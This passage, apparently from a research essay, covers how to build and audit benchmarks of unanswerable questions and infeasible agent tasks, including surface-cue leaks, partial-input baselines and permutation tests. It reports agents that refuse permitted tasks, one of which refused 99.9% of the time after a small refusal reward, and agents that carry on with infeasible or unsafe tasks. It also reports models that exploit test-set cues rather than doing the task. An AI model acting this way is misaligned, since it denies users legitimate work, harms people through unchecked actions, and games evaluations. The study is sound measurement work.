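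The model may have done poorly without decoys because SQuAD 2.0 required its writers to provide a plausible wrong answer, so the model saw few questions with no candidate answer. It could learn when to accept a candidate and when to treat the question as suspicious without learning that a question asking for a date has no answer if the passage contains no date.

Sulem and colleagues got better results by first training the model on MultiNLI, whose "neutral" label covers statements that a text neither supports nor contradicts. The model then abstained on 75.6% of the unanswerable questions without a decoy and 46.4% of those with one. It also did better on answerable questions, so it wasn't simply abstaining more often on everything.

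#### Keeping the question and changing the paragraph

Davis describes a set of picture questions that Mahendru and colleagues built in 2017. They kept each question and changed the picture, much as Variant B keeps the request and changes the room list. For "Why is the ground wet?", they looked for a similar picture in which the ground was dry.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, did something similar with text, pairing each answerable question with related paragraphs from elsewhere in the dataset. They used six models to select difficult pairs, keeping the pairs that at least two models classified as answerable. They then removed pairs that probably did contain an answer. Experts checked 100 of the remaining questions from SQuAD and found that 6% were answerable, about the same as Rajpurkar and colleagues' figure for human-written questions.

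They applied the method to SQuAD and to HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several paragraphs. The table shows the average F1 of six models after training on each collection. All three columns give scores on SQuAD questions.

| Training data | Answerable | Crowdworkers' unanswerable | AGent's unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 49.4 |
| AGent, from SQuAD | 87.0 | 29.6 | 81.4 |
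| AGent, from HotpotQA | 59.1 | 46.1 | 87.6 |

Models that had learned one kind of unanswerable question did badly on the other, although in both cases the paragraph lacks the answer. The 49.4 is partly by design, because the filter kept pairs that had fooled models of the same six types. The filter doesn't explain the 29.6 in the other direction.

Oddly, in the last row, models trained on HotpotQA recognised AGent's SQuAD questions better than models trained on those very questions. The HotpotQA models were probably more inclined to abstain, given their low score on answerable questions, but that should have helped just as much with the crowdworkers' questions, where they scored only 46.1. They may have learned to notice that a paragraph is about something slightly different, or they may have learned a trace of the AGent method itself, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

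### Human writers or simple edits?

The results from 2018 favoured human writers over rule-based edits. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion using similar edits. Its program replaces a word with its antonym, or a name with another name of the same type from the same text. If several antonym versions are possible, the program keeps the one that a language model scores as most natural.

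Three people rated these questions alongside others from SQuAD 2.0:

| | Program | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Related to the paragraph (0 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Readable (1 to 3) | 2.69 | 2.91 |

The program made mistakes that a human writer might have caught. It turned a question about whom Chopin's father married into "Chopin's mother married who?", but the sentence that answers the original question also answers this one. It also generated a question about when Christopher Columbus began splitting up large high schools in the Bronx. Anyone who knows who Columbus was can tell, without reading the paragraph, that this question is unanswerable.

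Adding name swaps to the training data raised the F1 of the larger BERT on SQuAD 2.0 from 81.2 to 83.6. Some of this gain could come from patterns that the program shares with the crowdworkers, who often swapped names and antonyms too. But antonym swaps also raised the same model's score on TyDi QA, whose unanswerable questions were not written to fool a system, from 54.4 to 63.7. So models, or at least weaker ones, seem to learn something more general from the edits. Name swaps did not improve the larger RoBERTa's score on SQuAD 2.0.

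These findings are consistent with those from 2018 because the two studies measured different things. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested how easily a system could recognise edited questions after training on similar ones, while Gautam and colleagues tested whether edited questions were useful as training material. An example can be useful for training even if it is easy to recognise. Gautam and colleagues' readability ratings can't show whether the edited questions were easy to recognise, because they include no answerable questions for comparison. For a test set, the 2018 result is more relevant and favours human writers, although their questions also need to be checked for overuse of "never".

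### What carries over to agent tasks

Decoys are useful in infeasible task variants too. If a builder deletes room 4B, which the agent needs, but leaves 4A and 4C on the list, the agent has to notice that 4B is missing. An empty list would make this obvious. But some variants should have no decoy, because the results of Sulem and colleagues suggest that a system can handle difficult cases and still fail when there is nothing suitable at all.

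Builders can also have the same people write feasible and infeasible tasks in the same session, which SQuAD 2.0 did not do. If a count shows that "without" appears mostly in the infeasible tasks, the writers can add feasible tasks that use the word.

Even when only the environment changes, as in Variant B, an agent may still be able to spot the infeasible task by crudely comparing the request with the environment. It could stop whenever few of the request's words appear in the file names or lists it has opened. But it would then refuse to book "the big room upstairs" even if a calendar note says that this means 4B.

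Labels for agent tasks will be harder to check than those in SQuAD 2.0. The people who measured human accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 were supposed to spend one minute on each question and could see the whole article, but 7% to 11% of the "unanswerable" questions still turned out to have answers. Someone checking an agent task also has to rule out workarounds, which OSWorld's builders sometimes missed.

The 63% figure doesn't carry over to agent benchmarks. Asai and Choi trained their classifier on 130,319 questions, while many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks and no training set. An agent seeing such a benchmark for the first time can use only cues it recognises from elsewhere, such as a strange name. But the cues may be stronger if a single person or model wrote all the infeasible tasks.

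Agents also have more reason to rely on cues. A reading system gets the paragraph along with the question, but an agent has to decide to open the room list, and it saves a tool call if it reacts to the wording of the request instead.

Finally, a quarter of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions ask for something that the accompanying paragraph leaves out. For example, "Who discovered Y. pestis?", which asks about the bacterium that causes plague, counts as unanswerable because the paragraph doesn't mention Alexandre Yersin. An agent with a web browser could look up his name, so the question would be a feasible task for it.

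## How can one test whether infeasibility shows from surface features alone?

Asai and Choi tested SQuAD 2.0 by hiding the paragraphs from a classifier and counting how often it still picked out the unanswerable questions. A tester can examine an agent benchmark in the same way, but must hide more, because a request can conflict with the tool list, a file, or a record that the agent finds only after several steps.

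No agent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to report such a test for infeasible tasks. The closest is Liu and colleagues' 25% ceiling for random guessing on pairs, but this doesn't measure how much the wording or the tool lists reveal about whether a task is feasible.

### Six baselines

One baseline isn't enough because each detects cues that others miss.

| Baseline | What it sees | What it can detect | What it misses |
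|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Nothing | The base rate | Every other cue |
| Counts | Length of the request, number of tools | Deleted sentences, added conditions, removed tools | Edits that leave the counts unchanged |
| Bag of words | The request's words, without their order | Telltale words, names of programs | Word order, words it never met in training |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The whole request | Recurring phrases and sentence patterns | Cues too rare to learn from a few hundred tasks |
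| Strong language model, no extra training | The whole request | Odd names, cues familiar from other tests | Quirks of this test set |
| Strong language model, tool list only | Names and descriptions of the tools | Gaps in a family of tools | Whether the request needs the missing tool |

Always giving the most common label is a reminder of how misleading plain accuracy can be. *AnyAct* (2026), which reuses 198 of OSWorld's tasks, lists how many are infeasible in each program. There are 21 in all, so a guesser that calls everything feasible is right 89.4% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by giving both classes equal weight:

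balanced accuracy = ½ [hit rate + (1 − false stop rate)]

The same guesser gets 50% by this measure, because it recognises all of the feasible tasks and none of the infeasible ones.

A rule based only on the program's name could label a task infeasible if it uses the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code or the media player VLC. These programs account for 18 of the 21 infeasible tasks but only 48 of the 177 feasible ones. The rule's plain accuracy is 74.2%, which is worse than calling everything feasible, but its balanced accuracy is 79.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because we chose the three programs after seeing the answers. Still, 10 of the 26 GIMP tasks are infeasible, so the program's name is clearly a surface cue in this set.

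Counts can also help distinguish true answers from false ones. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has 790 questions that each come with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues classified 68.9% of the answers correctly with their six features that ignore meaning. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when they left out the number of negations. But negation is partly a matter of meaning here, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen.

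A bag-of-words classifier is useful mainly because a person can see which words it relies on. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used one to check whether German résumés written by language models revealed demographic traits. It weighted each term by how few texts contain it:

weight = count × [ln(*N*/*d*) + 1]

Here *N* is the number of texts and *d* is the number that contain the term. In a set of 1,000 requests, a word that appears in 40 of them gets a weight of 4.2 per occurrence, and a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 1. The study used this method rather than more powerful ones because it identifies the terms that reveal a trait. A test builder needs a similar list of terms to know which requests to rewrite.

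The strong language model is the baseline most like an agent with no prior exposure to the benchmark. Given a request, it estimates the probability that the request is infeasible. A probability is better than a yes or no because a model that labels every request feasible gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, even if it estimates that probability to be higher for the infeasible requests. The AUC would capture this difference.

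This model can also be right for good reasons, as with the 46-year-old YouTube video. If it scores well, the tester has to read the tasks it got right and count such cases separately.

### The procedure

1. Search everything the model will see for the answer itself.
2. Remove the information that establishes infeasibility.
3. Divide the tasks into five parts, called folds, and keep each original in the same fold as its variant.
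4. Train the classifier on four folds and let it label the fifth. Repeat until every task has a label from a classifier that did not train on it.
5. Calculate the balanced accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance.

An untrained language model needs no folds, so for that baseline the tester can skip steps 3 and 4.

The search in step 1 catches mistakes such as a task identifier that contains the word "infeasible". *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, found that its own program had been copying each task's success criteria into the prompt. The study introduced a script that lists the known solutions and searches every field the model can see for them and for paraphrases, such as "11 eggs" in a task about scaling a recipe. The script can't detect words that are merely more common in one class than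 in the other, so the classifiers check for those.

#### What to withhold

What the tester removes in step 2 depends on where the obstacle is. For the meeting-room tasks, the tester hides the room list. For tasks with a missing tool, the tester shows the classifier either the request or the tool list, but not both, because comparing them is the skill being tested.

Cheng and colleagues change only the tools, so a baseline that sees only the tool list is more relevant for their benchmark. But they have no variants that remove a tool the task doesn't need, so a tester could compare shortened lists only with complete ones.

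A classifier that sees only the request should be scored separately on those of Liu and colleagues' pairs where the request itself shows the obstacle, because there it may have found the real problem. In 97 pairs, the agent has to use a tool to discover the obstacle, so a score well above chance on those would much more strongly suggest that the classifier is relying on surface cues.

#### Why pairs have to stay together

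Suppose each original task and its variant have the same request, as in Luo and colleagues' 60 pairs, and the tester assigns the 120 tasks to five folds at random. For about 80% of the tasks, the classifier's training data will include the other member of the pair, which has the same words and the opposite label. A classifier that has memorised its training data will copy that label and be wrong. If it guesses on the remaining 20%, its overall accuracy will be about 10%.

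Most classifiers memorise less than this, but splitting pairs still lowers their scores. More seriously, this drop can hide a leak. If a telltale word would raise accuracy to 60% and split pairs lower it by 10 points, accuracy is 50% and the test set appears to have no leak.

A baseline that ignores the content of a task and guesses the most common label in the training data can score below chance. Suppose the tester has 60 pairs, each with one feasible and one infeasible task, and holds out one task at a time. Holding out an infeasible task leaves 59 infeasible and 60 feasible ones, so the baseline guesses "feasible" and is wrong. The reverse happens for each feasible task, so the baseline scores 0%.

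Keeping pairs together solves both problems. If the requests in each pair are identical, a classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one right and scores exactly 50%. Any other score means that the requests differ somewhere or the tester's program has a bug.

Pairs can also resemble other pairs. Liu and colleagues' 263 pairs share 42 simulated environments, and a builder may have made the same kind of edit several times in one environment. A tester can keep all tasks from an environment in one fold to find out which cues carry over to new environments. Random folds that keep pairs intact show what an agent could exploit after training on tasks from the same environments. It seems best to report both results.

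#### Comparing the score with chance

For the shuffling in step 6, the tester tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member to call infeasible, then reruns the training and scoring. After 999 such runs, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

If 12 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, *p* is 0.013. This method, called a *permutation test*, doesn't assume that the classifier's errors are independent, which they aren't when tasks come in pairs.

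A tester who tries six baselines and reports the highest score should also record the highest of the six scores in every shuffled run, because the best of six will often look good by chance. For a set like OSWorld, where some programs have more infeasible tasks than others, the tester can shuffle labels only among tasks for the same program. The test then shows whether the wording reveals anything about feasibility beyond what the program's name does.

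### How many tasks are enough?

WorkArena++ has 52 infeasible workflows at each level of difficulty. Suppose a tester adds 52 feasible controls and a classifier labels all 104 tasks. If it only guesses, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 104) = 4.9 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or 9.6 points. Any score between about 40% and 60% is therefore compatible with guessing.

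A leak can easily be smaller than that. If one infeasible task in ten contains an unmistakable sign and the rest contain none, the best possible classifier is right 55% of the time. With 104 tasks, its score would be distinguishable from chance only about one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting the leak would require about 780 tasks, or 390 pairs. If the leak allowed 60% accuracy, the same chance of detection would require about 190 tasks.

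Adding feasible tasks alone doesn't help much. With *m* infeasible and *n* feasible tasks, the margin for balanced accuracy around 50% is

1.96 × ½ √(0.25/*m* + 0.25/*n*)

For OSWorld's 27 infeasible and 334 feasible tasks, this is 9.8 points, slightly worse than for the 104 balanced tasks.

Builders with an automatic generator can avoid the problem by producing extra pairs just for the audit. Liu and colleagues' pipeline can generate new pairs on demand, and Cheng and colleagues already have 1,036 infeasible tasks. If each had a suitable control, the margin of error would be about 2 points.

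These margins describe how precisely the tester can measure a classifier's accuracy, but a small test set also makes the classifier harder to train. With 104 tasks and five folds, it learns from about 83 tasks at a time, so a phrase that appears in 5 infeasible tasks will appear in only about 4 of the training examples.

### Training on the test set

A baseline without extra training and one trained on the benchmark itself measure different things. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, ran both on benchmarks of questions about images and videos. They gave a language model, Qwen2-7B, only the text of each question and its answer options. They then split each test set into five folds, fine-tuned the model on four and scored it on the fifth, repeating this with a different held-out fold each time until every question had a score.

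The table shows the model's scores out of 100. The gain is what the model learned from the other folds.

| Test | No training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench gained most, and both use questions generated from templates. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. Many infeasible agent tasks also come from templates, so they could have similar regularities.

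An untrained model can miss such patterns. One scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to its 24.2 on MMStar, whose builders selected questions that require the image. Training then raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

On MMMU, by contrast, training barely changed the small model's score, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from its original training. A tester could compare the same two baselines on infeasible tasks. If a strong untrained model does well and training adds little, the cause is more likely to be background knowledge, a visible contradiction or a familiar cue than a quirk of the test set.

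A model doesn't need access to the test set to learn its patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so most of the gain may not have required the videos. An agent developer who trains on tasks from a benchmark's generator could get a similarly misleading improvement. However, extra tasks from the generator don't reveal every problem, because the builder's choice of which tasks to keep can create patterns that exist only in the final set.

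The size of the gain also depends on how the tester scores answers in the wrong format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave these answers the score of a random guess. If they had marked these answers wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points rather than 13.1, but some of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. An agent baseline could have the same problem if an untrained model writes "I don't think this will work" instead of the required "infeasible".

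### Measuring a leak in bits

Accuracy ignores how confident a classifier is. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that takes confidence into account. *V* stands for a family of models, such as all versions of BERT that training could produce. The *usable information* in an input is the amount by which it reduces the family's uncertainty about the label:

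usable information = H(label) − H(label | input)

To estimate it, a tester fine-tunes one model on the inputs and another on blank inputs, which can learn only the base rate. H is each model's average value of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, measured on tasks it did not train on. For a single task, the formula becomes

information = log₂ [probability with the input / probability without it]

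In a balanced set, the model with blank inputs gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the other model reads a request and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the request contains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, of information about the label. If it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the value is −2.32 bits, which means the request misled the model. Sorting the infeasible tasks by this value shows which ones are easiest to identify from the request alone.

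The measure also makes it easy to compare parts of an input. For SNLI's contradictions, the premise and hypothesis together provided 1.31 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common labels. The hypothesis alone provided 0.59 bits and the premise alone practically none. Several hypotheses with different labels often share a premise, much as Luo and colleagues' feasible and infeasible tasks share a request. Shuffling all the words left 1.22 bits, so word order mattered little.

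A tester can also measure what one cue adds to another. In a dataset of offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 words, many of them slurs, provided 0.490 bits of information about the label. The words still provided 0.482 bits when the model was also given each post's tone, positive or negative, so tone accounted for almost none of that information. The same calculation could show how much the wording of OSWorld's requests reveals about feasibility beyond what the program's name reveals.

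Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the estimate may be unreliable for small datasets. A classifier that is right 60% of the time, and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.6, extracts only about 0.03 bits per task. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 once in 104 tasks, the average falls by about 0.05 bits, which makes the estimate negative. For a few hundred tasks, balanced accuracy with a permutation test is probably safer.

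### Choosing between the original and the variant

Another test is to show a model both members of a pair, in random order, and ask which one is infeasible. Guessing again gives 50% accuracy in this *forced choice*, but the model must pick one, so a tendency to call everything feasible can't mask a difference it detects.

Picking the infeasible task from a pair with one of each kind (forced choice) is easier than judging one task at a time. In the signal detection model, an agent with sensitivity d′ that sets its threshold halfway between the two classes judges a share Φ(d′/2) of single tasks correctly, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If it instead picks the more suspicious task from each pair, it is right on a share Φ(d′/√2) of pairs. For the agent with a d′ of 1.53, these shares are 78% and 86%.

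The difference can be much larger for matched pairs, because whatever the two tasks share cancels out. For example, the word problems have four to eight sentences, and each variant is one sentence shorter. Length alone can reach 60% accuracy on single problems, but 100% when each problem is compared with its variant, because the variant is always the shorter of the two.

A forced-choice score can therefore greatly overstate what an agent could use on a single task, but it is still a good warning for the builder. If a strong model can't choose correctly from the requests alone, the requests probably contain few cues that this model can recognise. If it can, the builder should ask it to explain its choices and then measure the suspected cue on single tasks.

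Results on TruthfulQA suggest how far apart two such scores can be, although the comparison isn't clean. Namjoo and colleagues' features classified 68.9% of single answers correctly. They cite another study in which a fine-tuned language model saw both answers without the question and chose correctly 83% of the time. Some of the difference must come from the stronger model, which may also have had information about which answer was true.

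### Why a failed baseline doesn't prove that a test is clean

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets that contain an obvious giveaway and still pass these tests. They copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but one that is also given the premise can read the answer there.

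Checking the premise alone would expose this trick, so they made another dataset that puts one code word in each sentence. The two words together always reveal the label, but neither sentence is useful alone. For example, A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D, and contradiction if it contains F. Other premise codes give B, D and F different meanings.

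Real data can have milder versions of this problem. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses and got 70.1% right. Adding just the last noun of each premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word fixed about 15% of the first classifier's errors. One premise described a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." Given only "camera" and the hypothesis, the classifier correctly predicted a contradiction, probably because people in the training captions often smile at cameras.

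Agent tasks have more parts that can combine in this way. Suppose a calendar normally has ten tools and an email program nine, and each infeasible variant lacks one. If all four kinds of task are equally common, a classifier can reach 50% accuracy from the program's name alone and 75% from the number of tools alone, because a list of nine could be a complete email list or a shortened calendar list. With both the name and the number, it can identify every infeasible variant, even though neither feature shows whether the request needs the missing tool.

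A tester can look for such combinations by starting with a classifier that sees only the request, then giving it small pieces of the environment that shouldn't reveal whether the task is feasible, such as the number of tools, the dates of the files or the length of a list without its entries. If one of these raises the classifier's score, the tester has found a cue that the separate baselines missed.

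The environment can also contain a trace unrelated to the request. Luo and colleagues automatically improved an agent's harness by practising on pairs from the same pipeline that produced the first version of their test. Correct stops on the test rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completed feasible tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%. The improvement in both measures suggests better judgement, as do the changes they describe, such as comparing evidence from several sources. They also used different subject areas for practice and testing, and revised the test pairs by hand.

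If the pipeline leaves the same mark whenever it alters a database, the harness could have learned to use that mark. A request-only classifier couldn't rule this out, because it would still score exactly 50%. A classifier given only the databases could detect the mark if the mark were consistent enough.

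## Does a model that could use a surface cue in fact use it?

Suppose a classifier that sees only the requests judges 70% of them correctly, and an agent also does well on the same benchmark. It is tempting to conclude that the agent used the same cues as the classifier. But that conclusion runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- The test set contains a cue. For example, "archived" is more common in infeasible requests than in feasible ones.
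- A classifier trained on the set can learn the cue.
- The evaluated agent relies on the cue, so it would stop less often if the word disappeared and nothing else changed.

Counting words can show that a cue exists, and a surface-only baseline can show that a classifier can learn it. But these methods don't run the agent, so they can't show whether it uses the cue. An agent that has never seen the benchmark can't know that its builder often used the word "archived" in infeasible tasks.

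Training the agent on tasks from the same generator closes this gap, because the agent then has the same chance to learn the cue as the classifier had. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 learned that "never" signals an unanswerable question, and Tran and colleagues could make such models abstain by adding a sentence with "not" to the paragraph. Still, a trained agent may not need the cue, because it can open the room list, which predicts feasibility better than any word in the request.

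### Crossing the cue with feasibility

A tester can find out what an agent relies on by varying the cue and the task's feasibility separately. For the meeting-room task, this means testing ordinary and odd room names, each with the room on the list and with it missing. The table shows invented stop rates for four agents.

| Agent | Ordinary name, on list | Ordinary name, missing | Odd name, on list | Odd name, missing |
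|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the name | 6% | 10% | 86% | 90% |
| Checks the list | 4% | 88% | 6% | 90% |
| Does one or the other at random | 5% | 49% | 46% | 90% |
| Checks the list only if the name is odd | 4% | 12% | 8% | 92% |

A test made of originals and Variant As uses only the first and last columns of numbers, where all four agents look alike. With all four columns, the tester can calculate two average effects:

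effect of an odd name = ½ [(odd, on list − ordinary, on list) + (odd, missing − ordinary, missing)]

effect of a missing room = ½ [(ordinary, missing − ordinary, on list) + (odd, missing − odd, on list)]

For the agent that follows the name, an odd name raises the stop rate by 80 percentage points and a missing room raises it by 4. For the agent that checks the list, an odd name raises it by 2 points and a missing room by 84.

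The other two agents have similar averages, at 41 and 44 points for the one that chooses at random and 42 and 46 for the one that checks odd names. But when a real room has an odd name, the random agent refuses 46% of requests and the agent that checks odd names refuses 8%. The second agent responds to an odd name only by opening the list, and it then bases its decision on the list, which is the right evidence. However, it rarely notices when a room with an ordinary name is missing. The tester therefore has to report all four stop rates.

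With 50 tasks in each column, the 95% margin for an average effect is at most 14 points. The difference between the name's effect on listed rooms and its effect on missing ones distinguishes the last agent, and the margin for that difference is twice as wide. Using the same odd names for listed and missing rooms also helps, because otherwise the listed rooms' names may simply sound less odd.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on infeasible agent tasks. The closest evidence comes from tests of language understanding.

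### Models that could ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept the cue and changed the correct answer. They used RoBERTa trained on SNLI and on δ-NLI, where the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Without the context, accuracy was 70% on SNLI and 65% on δ-NLI, compared with 91% and 82% with it.

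They then picked test examples that a context-free model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain cues. They rewrote the context of 600 of these examples by hand. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would still label it a contradiction.

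| Original label | New label | RoBERTa correct |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The table covers the 300 SNLI examples. On the 300 δ-NLI examples, the model got about 75% right. If it had ignored the context, it would have repeated its old answers and got nearly everything wrong, so it was using the context despite the cues in its training data.

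The 42% contradicts Srikanth and Rudinger's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. SNLI's neutral hypotheses typically add details, and the model may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutrality even after the premise confirmed them. With only 50 examples in that row, the rewritten premises could also just have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score shows that a model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is.

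Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger, automatic test and got less reassuring results. They replaced one part of each input, such as the premise, with the same part of another example chosen at random. The two parts were then almost always unrelated, so a model that had found a relation between the original parts should change its answer. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI (also called MNLI) did so in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases, while models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so in 97.6% to 99.5%.

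The SQuAD 2.0 test included only questions that the model had answered, so it shows that the model abstains when a question is paired with the wrong paragraph, but not why it abstains on a question that contains "never". As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that only counted shared words would also pass the test, because a question and a randomly chosen paragraph share few words.

Elazar and colleagues also found that a few examples can change what a model relies on. Given only instructions, GPT-3 changed its answer in 92.9% of the MNLI cases. This fell to 66.0% with three solved examples in the prompt and 62.0% with nine, while its ordinary accuracy rose. They suspect that GPT-3 had memorised the benchmark, but it is hard to see why that would matter only after the examples were added, unless the examples helped the model recognise the test. Either way, a test builder who puts solved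 infeasible tasks in the prompt may be teaching the model the cue.

### Answers without the question

Models can also exploit a cue without further training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, along with 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by LLaMA-2 70B, which got 58.5% right on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answer was correct.

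Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the answers by giving them the question with blank or identical options, so that only a remembered letter could help. The models did little better than always choosing the most common letter. Another possibility was that the models inferred the missing question from the options. When LLaMA had to write a question to fit the options and then answer it, it wrote an answerable question and chose the right answer in 43 of the sampled cases. In 42% of these, the question meant the same as the original. An agent might similarly see a calendar without a "delete event" tool and guess that the builder's task was to cancel a meeting. It would still not have compared the actual request with the tools.

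A model that does well without the question may still use the question when it has it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions in pairs. The two questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can't beat 50%. They ranked 12 models on these questions and on the source datasets, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.88 with five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only three or four pairs of models changed order.

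Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of these models' ranks was due to the answer options alone. But removing the cues would also have left the order unchanged if they had helped every model by about the same amount. A similar result on infeasible tasks would show which agent is better at noticing them, but not how much of its score comes from surface cues.

### Training on synthetic unanswerable problems

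Developers often train models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that this training makes models less likely to respond that a problem has no answer. One model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people.

As a remedy, they used the language model o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a fact or making it vague. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these variants and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table gives refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions after training without and with the variants.

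| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Problems edited by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Shi and colleagues infer that the models had learned more than surface heuristics, because the gains carried over from mathematics to SelfAware, which contains factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all five of their tests with answerable questions are mainly mathematics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests. Running the models on SelfAware's answerable questions would show whether this happened.

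The evidence is better within mathematics. After training with the variants, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of the school problems in GSM8K, so it wrongly refused at most 12% of them. It refused 81% of the problems in UMWP. However, UMWP is not entirely independent of the training data, because the paper that introduced it also inspired the five kinds of edit that o3-mini made. One kind deletes the question, which a short script could probably detect.

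Other results cast doubt on broad transfer. In the AGent experiments, reading comprehension models trained on one kind of unanswerable question did badly on another. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models to abstain on questions about time and found some improvement on other subjects, but concluded that the ability is hard to transfer.

A higher refusal rate after training can also just mean that the model refuses more of everything. In an extreme case from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to follow each refusal with the missing information or a question that asks for it, which gives a grader something to check besides the refusal.

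### Agents that carry on regardless

*Just Do It!?* suggests that agents often don't stop at plainly absurd requests. If they relied heavily on odd wording, they should at least stop at those. The paper introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 computer tasks, and uses a language model to judge whether an agent shows "blind goal-directedness", meaning that it pursues the goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. On average, the nine models tested did so in 80.8% of tasks.

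For the 30 tasks with contradictory or infeasible goals, the average rate was 87.4%, ranging from 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents fully carried out what they intended in only 28.9% of these tasks, partly because nearly half of the tasks are impossible.

Some requests contain obviously strange numbers, such as a crop to −400 × −500 pixels or a swap partition of 20,000 GB. An agent that stopped at every strange number would have caught these. The high rates therefore suggest that agents often fail to act on obvious cues. The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the builders refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

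When an agent did stop, we can't tell whether it compared 20,000 GB with the size of the disk or only reacted to the large number. A request for a 20,000 MB partition would help distinguish the two, because it keeps the number but could fit on the test machine's 54 GB disk if enough space were free. BLIND-ACT has no such feasible counterparts, which also makes it hard to interpret the effect of a prompt that asked agents to reflect before each step. The prompt lowered Claude Opus 4's rate across all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1%, but it may also have made the agent more likely to refuse feasible requests.

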